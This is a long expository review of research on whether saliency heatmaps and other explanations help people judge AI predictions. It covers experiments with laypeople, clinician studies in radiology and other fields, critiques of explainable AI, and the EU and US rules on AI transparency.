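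The team repeated the experiment at an arts festival in Linz. Visitors looked for model mushrooms in an artificial forest and scanned each one with a tablet to see the app's prediction. The researchers had usable data from 328 visitors. The explanations again significantly improved decisions, but some of the first experiment's results on people's stated trust and their opinion of the app didn't recur.

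The two experiments couldn't show whether the heatmaps or the similar pictures had helped. Many festival visitors said that they had mostly looked at the similar pictures, and the team had the impression that people found Grad-CAM hard to use. In a third experiment, 501 people saw either no explanation or only one kind:

- a Grad-CAM map
- similar pictures
- maps labelled with what the network had detected

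The similar pictures improved decisions the most, as in the earlier experiment with ImageNet photographs. The first two mushroom experiments are therefore good evidence that explanations help, but only weak evidence that heatmaps do.

The team also sorted the explanations by whether they would reassure a user or raise doubts. A heatmap that highlighted only the background would raise doubts. They expected an explanation to be most useful when it reassured users about a correct prediction or raised doubts about a wrong one. The similar pictures and the labelled maps seemed particularly effective in those cases.

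A heatmap can also give a false sense of safety, for example if it neatly marks the mushroom in a photo of a death cap that the app calls edible. Explanations would improve trust in general only if they looked suspicious more often for wrong predictions than for right ones. The experiment can't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers hand-picked the examples from hundreds of images to include both reassuring and suspicious explanations.

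Heatmaps may be more useful for text. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists an experiment on spotting deceptive reviews in which highlighted words improved people's decisions but similar examples didn't. Comparing two whole reviews takes much longer than reading a highlighted word, whereas two pictures of mushrooms are easy to compare.

### Trust in skin-lesion predictions

In the mushroom experiments, the researchers inferred from participants' decisions that their trust had become more appropriate. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with a model's performance more directly in their skin-lesion study. Each of the 418 participants judged 15 pictures of moles or melanomas. Each picture came with a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a reliability score, and a saliency map with an outline of the lesion drawn by experts. The reliability score was low if the picture was unlike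 those used to train the model.

The researchers divided the pictures into five sets, each with some right and some wrong predictions, and gave each participant one set. They included cases where the displays conflicted. In one, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the saliency map overlapped the experts' outline by 90%, but the reliability score was only 11. Someone who checked only whether the highlights were in the right place would have missed the low reliability score.

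Participants' average trust in the predictions was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their average estimate of the predictions' accuracy was 0.72. Their average trust didn't differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions they had seen. But as with the three users in the first table, a matching average doesn't show that people recognised which predictions were correct. Ventura and colleagues also suspect that the match may be a coincidence.

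They tested whether a better introduction would help. Before the task, one group saw no examples, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and was also told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction and the heatmap.

The examples alone did not significantly change trust or its calibration. The warning had a small effect compared with seeing no examples, but only on the ratings of individual predictions. Even for those ratings, its effect on the calibration of trust was significant for only three of the six measures of the model's performance. The paper's discussion calls the effect inconsistent, which fits these results better than the abstract's claim that it is reliable.

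The set of pictures accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the model's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues take this to mean that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the sets could produce this result even if nobody noticed any. If everyone rated every prediction at 0.70, their trust would match the model's performance on a set with 70% accuracy and be 20 points too high on a set with 50%. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so people probably noticed some differences, but not many.

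People's general readiness to trust AI, measured before they saw the system, was one of the most consistent predictors of their ratings. Questionnaire scores for trust in a model may therefore partly reflect this general readiness rather than the model or its heatmaps.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that participants' trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because they couldn't fit a dependable statistical model of how calibration changed over time. The participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, so they couldn't find out which predictions they had been wrong to trust. Because every participant saw a heatmap with every picture, the experiment can't show whether or how the heatmaps affected calibration.

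## What happens when clinicians use heatmaps?

Clinicians should be better able than most people to use heatmaps. The argument for LIME depends on a doctor knowing which features should matter, and most participants in the skin-lesion and mushroom experiments lacked that knowledge. A radiologist can judge whether the patch that a heatmap highlights on an X-ray covers diseased tissue. But this helps only if the patch usually covers the disease when the model is right, and if radiologists reject the model's answer when the patch is elsewhere.

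### Do medical heatmaps point to the disease?

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, on networks that recognise these findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely experts agree.

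The researchers used two measures. The first is the area shared by the heatmap and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. The second is the hit rate from the pointing game, which is how often the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average it scored 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29.4% lower on hit rate. It did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

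A doctor who judged the network by its heatmaps would have greatly underestimated how well it recognised medical devices such as tubes. It scored 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so missed findings don't explain the mismatch. They couldn't tell whether it came from the heatmap method or from the network using something other than the disease. Like other comparisons with human outlines, this one measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but the result still matters to a doctor who uses the heatmap to find the disease. The heatmaps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. They came from groups of 30 networks used together, and heatmaps from a single network overlapped less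 with the outlines for all ten findings.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on X-rays of patients with pneumonia or a collapsed lung. It scored each heatmap as a detector of diseased pixels. The score combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels that are diseased) with recall (the share of diseased pixels that are highlighted) over all possible brightness cut-offs. A perfect map scores 1.

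The researchers compared the heatmaps with two alternatives. One was a network they had trained on radiologists' markings to locate the disease. The other was a single map, used for every patient, that averaged all the markings in the training and validation data.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
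| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that did significantly better than the fixed map. A doctor could learn little from the other methods about where a particular patient's disease was, beyond where that disease usually occurs.

But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both sets of X-rays. A method passed if, after the model's weights were randomised, its maps resembled the originals less than maps of different patients resemble one another. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both sets. Guided backpropagation's maps had barely changed in the original test on ordinary photographs, so here too the result depends on the images and the pass mark.

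Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice, from different random starting points, and compared the heatmaps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the structural similarity of the heatmaps for collapsed lungs ranged from 0.176 with SmoothGrad to 0.643 with XRAI. The outputs of two networks trained to locate the disease had a similarity of 0.976, perhaps partly because most of an X-ray is healthy and both networks left the healthy areas blank. Two hospitals that trained the same type of network could therefore show doctors quite different heatmaps for the same patient.

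Every method failed at least one of the tests. Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to show where a disease is should train a model to locate it. Another option is to build the map into the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a network designed to show how each patch of the image contributes to its prediction, and tests it on the outlines from Saporta and colleagues. It recognised the ten findings about as well as a standard network (0.907 against 0.908 on the 0.5-to-1 scale), so a built-in explanation need not reduce accuracy much. Radiologists were still substantially better at locating the disease.

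### What clinicians see in a highlighted area

Even when a heatmap marks an important area, doctors may disagree about what the area contains. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed occlusion maps of 20 lung scans to 36 radiologists with an average of 11.5 years of experience. The radiologists described the highlighted areas in the terms they would use in a report, and agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 areas. The areas with almost perfect agreement showed normal structures such as blood vessels.

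The AI had classified three of the benign scans as malignant. Radiologists described the highlighted areas of these scans with some words associated with cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than they did for benign scans that the AI had classified correctly. The areas that misled the AI also looked suspicious to the radiologists, so highlighting them gave them no reason to reject its answer. This is the same problem as with the foxes' ears, although three scans are too few to show how often it happens.

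Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 12 UK radiographers who were qualified to diagnose from X-rays. The radiographers looked at X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, then at Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally at the AI's classification of each examination as normal or abnormal. For abnormal examinations, they disagreed with the heatmap 45.8% of the time. But the AI's classification matched the group's majority diagnosis in 26 of 30 examinations, so the AI was probably often right even when the radiographers thought its heatmap was wrong.

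The radiographers tended to trust the AI more when they agreed with its heatmap. The correlation was 0.52 or 0.58, depending on the measure, compared with 0.31 or 0.37 for agreement with its diagnosis. Imprecise heatmaps might therefore make clinicians distrust a model that is usually right. But a correlation can't prove this, and the right diagnosis was decided by a majority vote among radiographers who often disagreed.

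### Does a heatmap add anything to the AI's answer?

An AI's answer can improve a doctor's decisions even without an explanation. To measure what a heatmap adds, an experiment has to compare decisions made with the answer alone to decisions made with the answer and a heatmap.

Jin and colleagues did this with 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They graded the scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, give the results:

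| Information available | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and AI prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

Seeing the model's prediction significantly improved the neurosurgeons' accuracy, but adding the heatmap didn't significantly improve it further. If every neurosurgeon graded all 25 scans, the increase after the heatmap amounts to about 7 more correct decisions out of 875. Some of those may have come from looking at the scan again, since the heatmap was always shown last. Of the changes that the heatmaps prompted, 31% were wrong.

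In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) had four radiologists judge whether 200 suspicious lumps on mammograms were benign or malignant. Their accuracy was 75.0% without help and 75.3% with an occlusion map. It rose to 77.8% when they also saw the network's prediction and its certainty. Only the increase to 77.8% was statistically significant.

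The network alone was right about 73% of the time, a figure calculated from the paper's results for each type of lump. So the radiologists improved with advice from a network slightly less accurate than they were, which is possible because the network made different mistakes.

The experiment was a hard test for the heatmap because the radiologists first saw it without the prediction and couldn't know which diagnosis it supported. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that 55% of the changes based on the heatmap alone were wrong and that accuracy rose slightly, but with only two possible answers, accuracy must fall if most changes are wrong.

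Three of the four radiologists nevertheless valued the heatmap as a way to check the network's quality. At first they found it unintuitive, because it mainly highlighted the edges of a tumour, whereas they looked for features such as asymmetry, but they became more comfortable with it during the study. They said they would revise a diagnosis if the network was 70% to 80% certain and the heatmap was plausible. This would be a sensible rule if plausible heatmaps were more common for correct predictions, but the study didn't test that.

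Other studies in the review gave similar or worse results. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured saliency maps than with AI predictions alone. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, more detailed explanations, including the location of the tumour, made 28 clinicians less accurate than the simplest display did.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* found a larger benefit. Three radiologists assessed 912 images without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already seen every image once, which could have made them faster and more accurate. A bright spot also shows that the network classified something as suspicious, so the benefit may have come from the network's prediction rather than the heatmap's explanation of it.

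### A biased model with obvious heatmaps

A heatmap might be most useful when a model is badly wrong, but most of the experiments above included few such cases. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately created such cases in an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They published it in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, and the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it.

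Participants read descriptions of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, participants assessed two patients without AI, six with it and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

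The AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from a biased model for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. The heatmaps for the biased models were meant to be obviously wrong, for example by highlighting bones, whose density is related to age, instead of the lungs.

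Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy with predictions only | Accuracy with predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and heatmaps prevented little of that harm. With the biased model, the difference between the groups with and without heatmaps was 2.3 points before rounding, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are therefore consistent with heatmaps making the harm slightly worse or preventing well over half of it.

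Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have. With a model that predicts pneumonia from age, this means accepting a pneumonia prediction for an elderly patient with healthy lungs.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected people to notice the wrong heatmaps and ignore the predictions. The students who noticed the snow behind the wolves in the LIME experiment had at least studied machine learning. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 66.7% of Jabbour's participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Someone who didn't know this might assume that the AI had found something meaningful in the bones.

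Some participants may also not have looked closely at the heatmaps or understood what the colours meant. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. It also took place online, with clinicians whose median age was 34 and who weren't radiologists. Specialists might notice more, but doctors in a busy hospital have less time. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure would probably make people's errors with AI worse.

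The results resemble Müller's finding that heatmaps sometimes help people judge pictures when the AI is right, but not when it is wrong.

### Marked regions and similar cases

An experiment in 2022 tested a more precise kind of visual explanation with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from an imaginary AI system that was right about six and wrong about two. Roughly half the physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly informed the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of a patient with the suggested disease.

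Three expert radiologists, not a heatmap method, chose the boxes to imitate a very good system, and they made the boxes tighter when the AI's supposed confidence was higher. Computed heatmaps would often be less accurate, judging by the tests against radiologists' outlines.

| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
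| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians did significantly better with boxes. The difference was especially large for a rib fracture, which 64% diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% without one. A fracture can be hard to find, and a box shows where to look. When the advice was wrong, boxes made no significant difference, but the experiment had fewer of these cases and could have missed an effect.

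Physicians also accepted the AI's advice faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. It saves time when the advice is right but is dangerous when the advice is wrong. People with boxes still made more correct diagnoses overall (about 76%, against 71%), because most of the advice was right. This advantage would be smaller if the AI were wrong more often.

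Despite these effects, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type was better than none.

The way the example pictures were chosen may explain why boxes had the advantage here, while similar pictures helped people more than heatmaps in earlier experiments. The earlier experiments used the pictures that a real classifier treated as most similar, so they could show a mismatch. Here, experts chose a clear example of the suggested disease, which could make even a wrong suggestion look reasonable.

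Ud Din and colleagues mention another experiment with designed explanations, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, so even well-designed heatmaps may not solve the problem.

### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

Explanations can protect patients from bad AI advice only if doctors pay attention to them when the advice seems dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room. The doctors chose drug and fluid doses for a mannequin, then saw an AI's recommendation on a screen with four explanations beside it. These included a list of important features and similar cases from the training data, but none was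 an image heatmap.

The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. Most of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This wasn't a clear difference, but Nagendran and colleagues caution that they had too few participants to detect one.

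The doctors' opinions of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they looked at it, so those opinions were a poor guide to whether they had used it. However, looking time is an imperfect measure of use, since someone can also look at an explanation for a long time because it is confusing.

Another experiment on prescribing, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that showing the important features didn't significantly increase how closely people followed the AI. Several participants thought the features made no physiological sense. The paper points out that AI may be valuable because it finds patterns doctors don't know, but that doctors are likely to doubt an explanation based on such a pattern.

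### How strong is the evidence?

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI in medical imaging. Of the 51 they found, 37 used attribution methods, most commonly Grad-CAM. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies (65%). The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

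The results look favourable if we count how many studies found a benefit:

| What the study measured | Studies that measured it directly | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The count for diagnostic decisions is misleading as evidence that explanations help. It includes the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, most of which came from the AI's prediction rather than the heatmap. Other studies in the count may have the same problem, since some compare a doctor alone with a doctor who has both the prediction and an explanation.

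The high scores for understanding are also partly self-reported. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation. Higher trust scores are a benefit only if trust in the AI is warranted.

Few studies tested safety, and neither of the two that found a benefit relied on ordinary heatmaps. One showed doctors similar cases, and the other presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. In a third study, whose displays included SHAP, clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions in cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because only ten clinicians took part.

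Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often improve clinicians' opinions of an AI system but seldom clearly improve their decisions. They consider explanations based on examples or medical concepts more promising. In one study of prostate scans, for example, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly because the maps often marked the wrong place. In another, seven radiologists responded well to explanations based on medical concepts.

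The evidence for these alternatives is also limited. The largest study favouring examples compared LIME and relevance propagation with images altered to change the AI's answer. The altered images did much better, but the 118 participants, who make up about 14% of the 861 "clinicians" in the review, weren't medical experts. The prostate studies were small and differed in more than the type of explanation, so a direct comparison would be more convincing.

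### Studies with real patients

Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations with patients in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors didn't change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. The predictions and heatmaps came together, so the result doesn't show what the heatmaps contributed.

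A 2025 study at three medical centres had a better result. Diagnoses improved significantly with a system that explained its assessments of narrowed neck arteries during ultrasound examinations. This is encouraging evidence that such a system can work in practice, but again it doesn't prove that the explanations were responsible, because the improvement came from using the whole system.

In another 2025 study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals assessed explanations of AI results for ultrasound scans of unborn babies. The explanations outlined parts of the anatomy and described image quality. Clinicians found the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases. Unlike a heatmap, an outline with an anatomical name shows how the AI labelled that part of the scan, so the clinician can check the label directly.

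Some medical fields have even less evidence. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, found no study that tested whether showing a model's output to clinicians made them more accurate or changed their treatment plans. None of the 51 medical imaging studies measured whether explanations improved patients' health or followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI.

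## What would justify relying on a heatmap?

A hospital can have good reason to rely on a model without a heatmap, for instance if the model has done well on many patients like the hospital's. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call this extrinsic trust, because it rests on the model's observed performance. Intrinsic trust rests on understanding how the model reaches its answers and finding the reasoning sound. Either kind can be warranted. Advocates hope that heatmaps can support intrinsic trust. Critics who doubt this disagree among themselves about what users should rely on instead.

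### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision could seriously harm someone, developers should use models that people can follow directly, like the loan formula. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether the case at hand is in the other 10%.

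One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three simple rules do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS uses over 130 pieces of information, so typing errors are more likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

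Rudin also disputes the common belief that simpler models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to correct problems in the data.

Rudin gives saliency maps as an example of explanations that leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Publishing only the map for the correct label hides this problem.

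Rudin suggests banning complex models from certain high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies may earn less from a formula anyone can copy.

The case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by design, yet people still struggled to find its prediction among them. The argument that explanations must be wrong applies better to LIME, which fits a stand-in model, than to exact Shapley values, which are correct answers to a narrow question about the original model. Users may mistake them for answers to a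 broader question.

### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue against using explanations of single cases to justify trust in medical AI. Because a heatmap doesn't show which property of the highlighted area mattered, doctors may assume that the model used the sign they would have used. Doctors already use some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues likewise want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places.

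The experiment with biased models supports this view. Heatmaps prevented little of the harm from a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. A test on elderly patients without pneumonia would have exposed the fault before any doctor saw the model's advice.

But validation mainly describes groups of cases. If a model is right for 90% of patients, a doctor knows to expect one error in ten but not which patient it will affect. Results for smaller groups reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. Test data can also contain the same shortcuts as the training data. For example, networks could still recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals.

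### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps a person make a single decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow it in seconds.

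The check can only confirm that a route exists, since a faulty route doesn't prove that there is no other. It also depends on the question: if the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them does little to verify its answer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

An answer that is easy to check can be valuable even from a poor model. In one example, a person working alone identifies 80% of images correctly and the AI only 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and identify the remaining 90% themselves, still with 80% accuracy. Together they get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right, more than either would alone.

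Fok and Weld support the criterion with a table of results for 29 tasks from earlier experiments. It shows how often people working with an AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone.

| | Better with the explanation | Better, but also without it | Not better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

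The pattern is striking, but the researchers who reported it also judged which explanations allowed verification, in experiments whose results were already known. Of the five successes, four used written reasons, one used highlighted paths through mazes, and none used an image heatmap. An explanation could also improve decisions without meeting the high standard of beating both the person and the AI.

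The same kind of heatmap can justify relying on a prediction in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable source can be enough to confirm the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review can't show that the whole review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

Heatmaps are better suited to exposing a serious flaw, such as a lung-cancer model that highlights a mark outside the lungs, than to justifying trust in a model's predictions. According to Fok and Weld, this rarely improves decisions, because many wrong answers come with plausible explanations and a right answer can come with an implausible one. Even if the user doesn't reject that right answer, they still have to solve the case from scratch.

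For an isolated decision, some researchers consider it more important that a heatmap help people verify the model's answer than that it faithfully show how the model reached it. A heatmap that points to a visible fracture can help a doctor even if the model based its answer on something else, because the doctor then relies on what the X-ray shows, not on the model's reasoning. This justification differs from the one behind LIME, which required the explanation to show what the model had used.

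The criterion is also a problem for Rudin's position, because a readable model doesn't necessarily let anyone verify its prediction. Fok and Weld cite studies in which interpretable models gave no significant advantage over separate explanations. But those studies measured decisions, and a defendant who wants to challenge a risk score may still benefit from reading its rules.

Relying on a model can be justified without verifying its answer. Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate just because the advice turned out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. By this standard, some of what experiments count as overreliance is reasonable. However, someone who uses only past accuracy to choose between their own judgement and the AI's can't do better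 than the more accurate of the two. An explanation can improve on that only if it adds information about the particular case.

### A lesion, a blood value and a DNA motif

If an AI reports a broken rib and its heatmap marks a point on the X-ray, a radiologist can look there and see the break, which is close to the maze example. If the AI reports no fracture, though, the radiologist still has to search every rib. Looking at the marked area also doesn't settle the question when a lesion is still ambiguous once found, like the benign areas that looked suspicious to both the AI and the radiologists.

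Suppose a model predicts that a patient will need intensive care within two days, and a SHAP chart attributes most of the risk to a high potassium level. The doctor can check whether the laboratory reported that value, so the chart might expose a typing error. But a correct potassium value doesn't show that the prediction is correct. To judge that, the doctor would have to weigh the potassium level against everything else about the patient, which is the problem the model was meant to help with. The patient's future may also depend on things nobody has measured.

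Even a fairly unreliable heatmap could be worth using if experiments can test what it highlights. For example, a biologist can replace the letters of a highlighted DNA motif and measure in the laboratory whether a protein still binds. Suppose one in 4 highlighted motifs matters, compared with one in 100 chosen at random. The biologist would then need about 4 experiments per discovery instead of 100, and would still base the conclusion on the experiments.

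If changing the motif has no effect in the laboratory, the biologist can give the altered sequence to the model. A large drop in predicted binding would mean that the heatmap correctly identified something the model used, but the model was wrong about the DNA. If the prediction hardly changes, the heatmap was probably misleading.

### Heatmaps for developers

Developers can run similar experiments on a model, and the best argument for heatmaps is that they help developers choose which ones to run. A photograph contains far too many possible features to edit one by one, but a heatmap can point to a few specific ones to test, as it did with the tag on the horse pictures.

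The critics accept some of this. Fok and Weld think explanations may be better suited to debugging, audits and finding new knowledge than to individual decisions. Rudin writes that an explanation would have shown that a network was using the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Ghassemi and colleagues also see a role for explanations in developing and auditing models.

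The developer still needs a method that has passed basic faithfulness tests, with a baseline that suits the question. A poor method wastes time on false leads, but the greater risk is that it shows nothing unusual even when the model has a fault, and the developer stops looking. A company therefore can't justify trust in its model by reporting that its engineers found the heatmaps reasonable. Better evidence would be the faults they found, the changes they made and the model's accuracy on new data afterwards.

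### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on transparency requires heatmaps. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and many that form part of medical devices.

Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the risk of overreliance and override its output. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe a particular kind.

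Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant could qualify, but a patient whose X-ray an AI misread generally would not, because medical diagnosis isn't on the article's list of covered uses. A bank might include attributions in its explanation, but these would leave out any reasons its staff added. The article also sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Rudin saw a similar gap in earlier EU data-protection law, which didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete.

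Under the 2024 text, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

In 2024, the US FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also recommends clear information about the model, its data and its performance. FDA guidance of this kind is not binding.

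The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, comes closer to the verification criterion. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so a company can't get an X-ray classifier exempted by adding a heatmap.

### Recent attempts to make better maps

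Several recent papers try to fix weaknesses in the maps themselves. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, start from the user's question. "Why a husky?", "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and "Why a dog?" call for different maps. To compare two classes, they explain the difference between the class scores. Suppose a model uses these formulas:

husky = 3 × fur + 2 × blue eyes

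shih-tzu = 3 × fur + 1 × flat face

The difference is 2 × blue eyes − 1 × flat face. Fur cancels because it supports both classes equally. The same subtraction would remove whatever the husky and flute maps in Rudin's example had in common.

Elisha and colleagues also propose four measures of faithfulness for such maps, based on removing the highlighted pixels. They had no human participants, so their results can't show whether people interpret the new maps correctly or whether these are the questions people want answered.

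*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) changes the unit that receives a score. Its software divides a picture into connected light and dark shapes, some nested inside others, and estimates a Shapley value for each. It also labels the shapes by size and form, so an explanation might be that a large elongated shape supported the prediction. This gives more information than a location alone, but the model may have used the shape's colour or texture rather than the size and form in the label.

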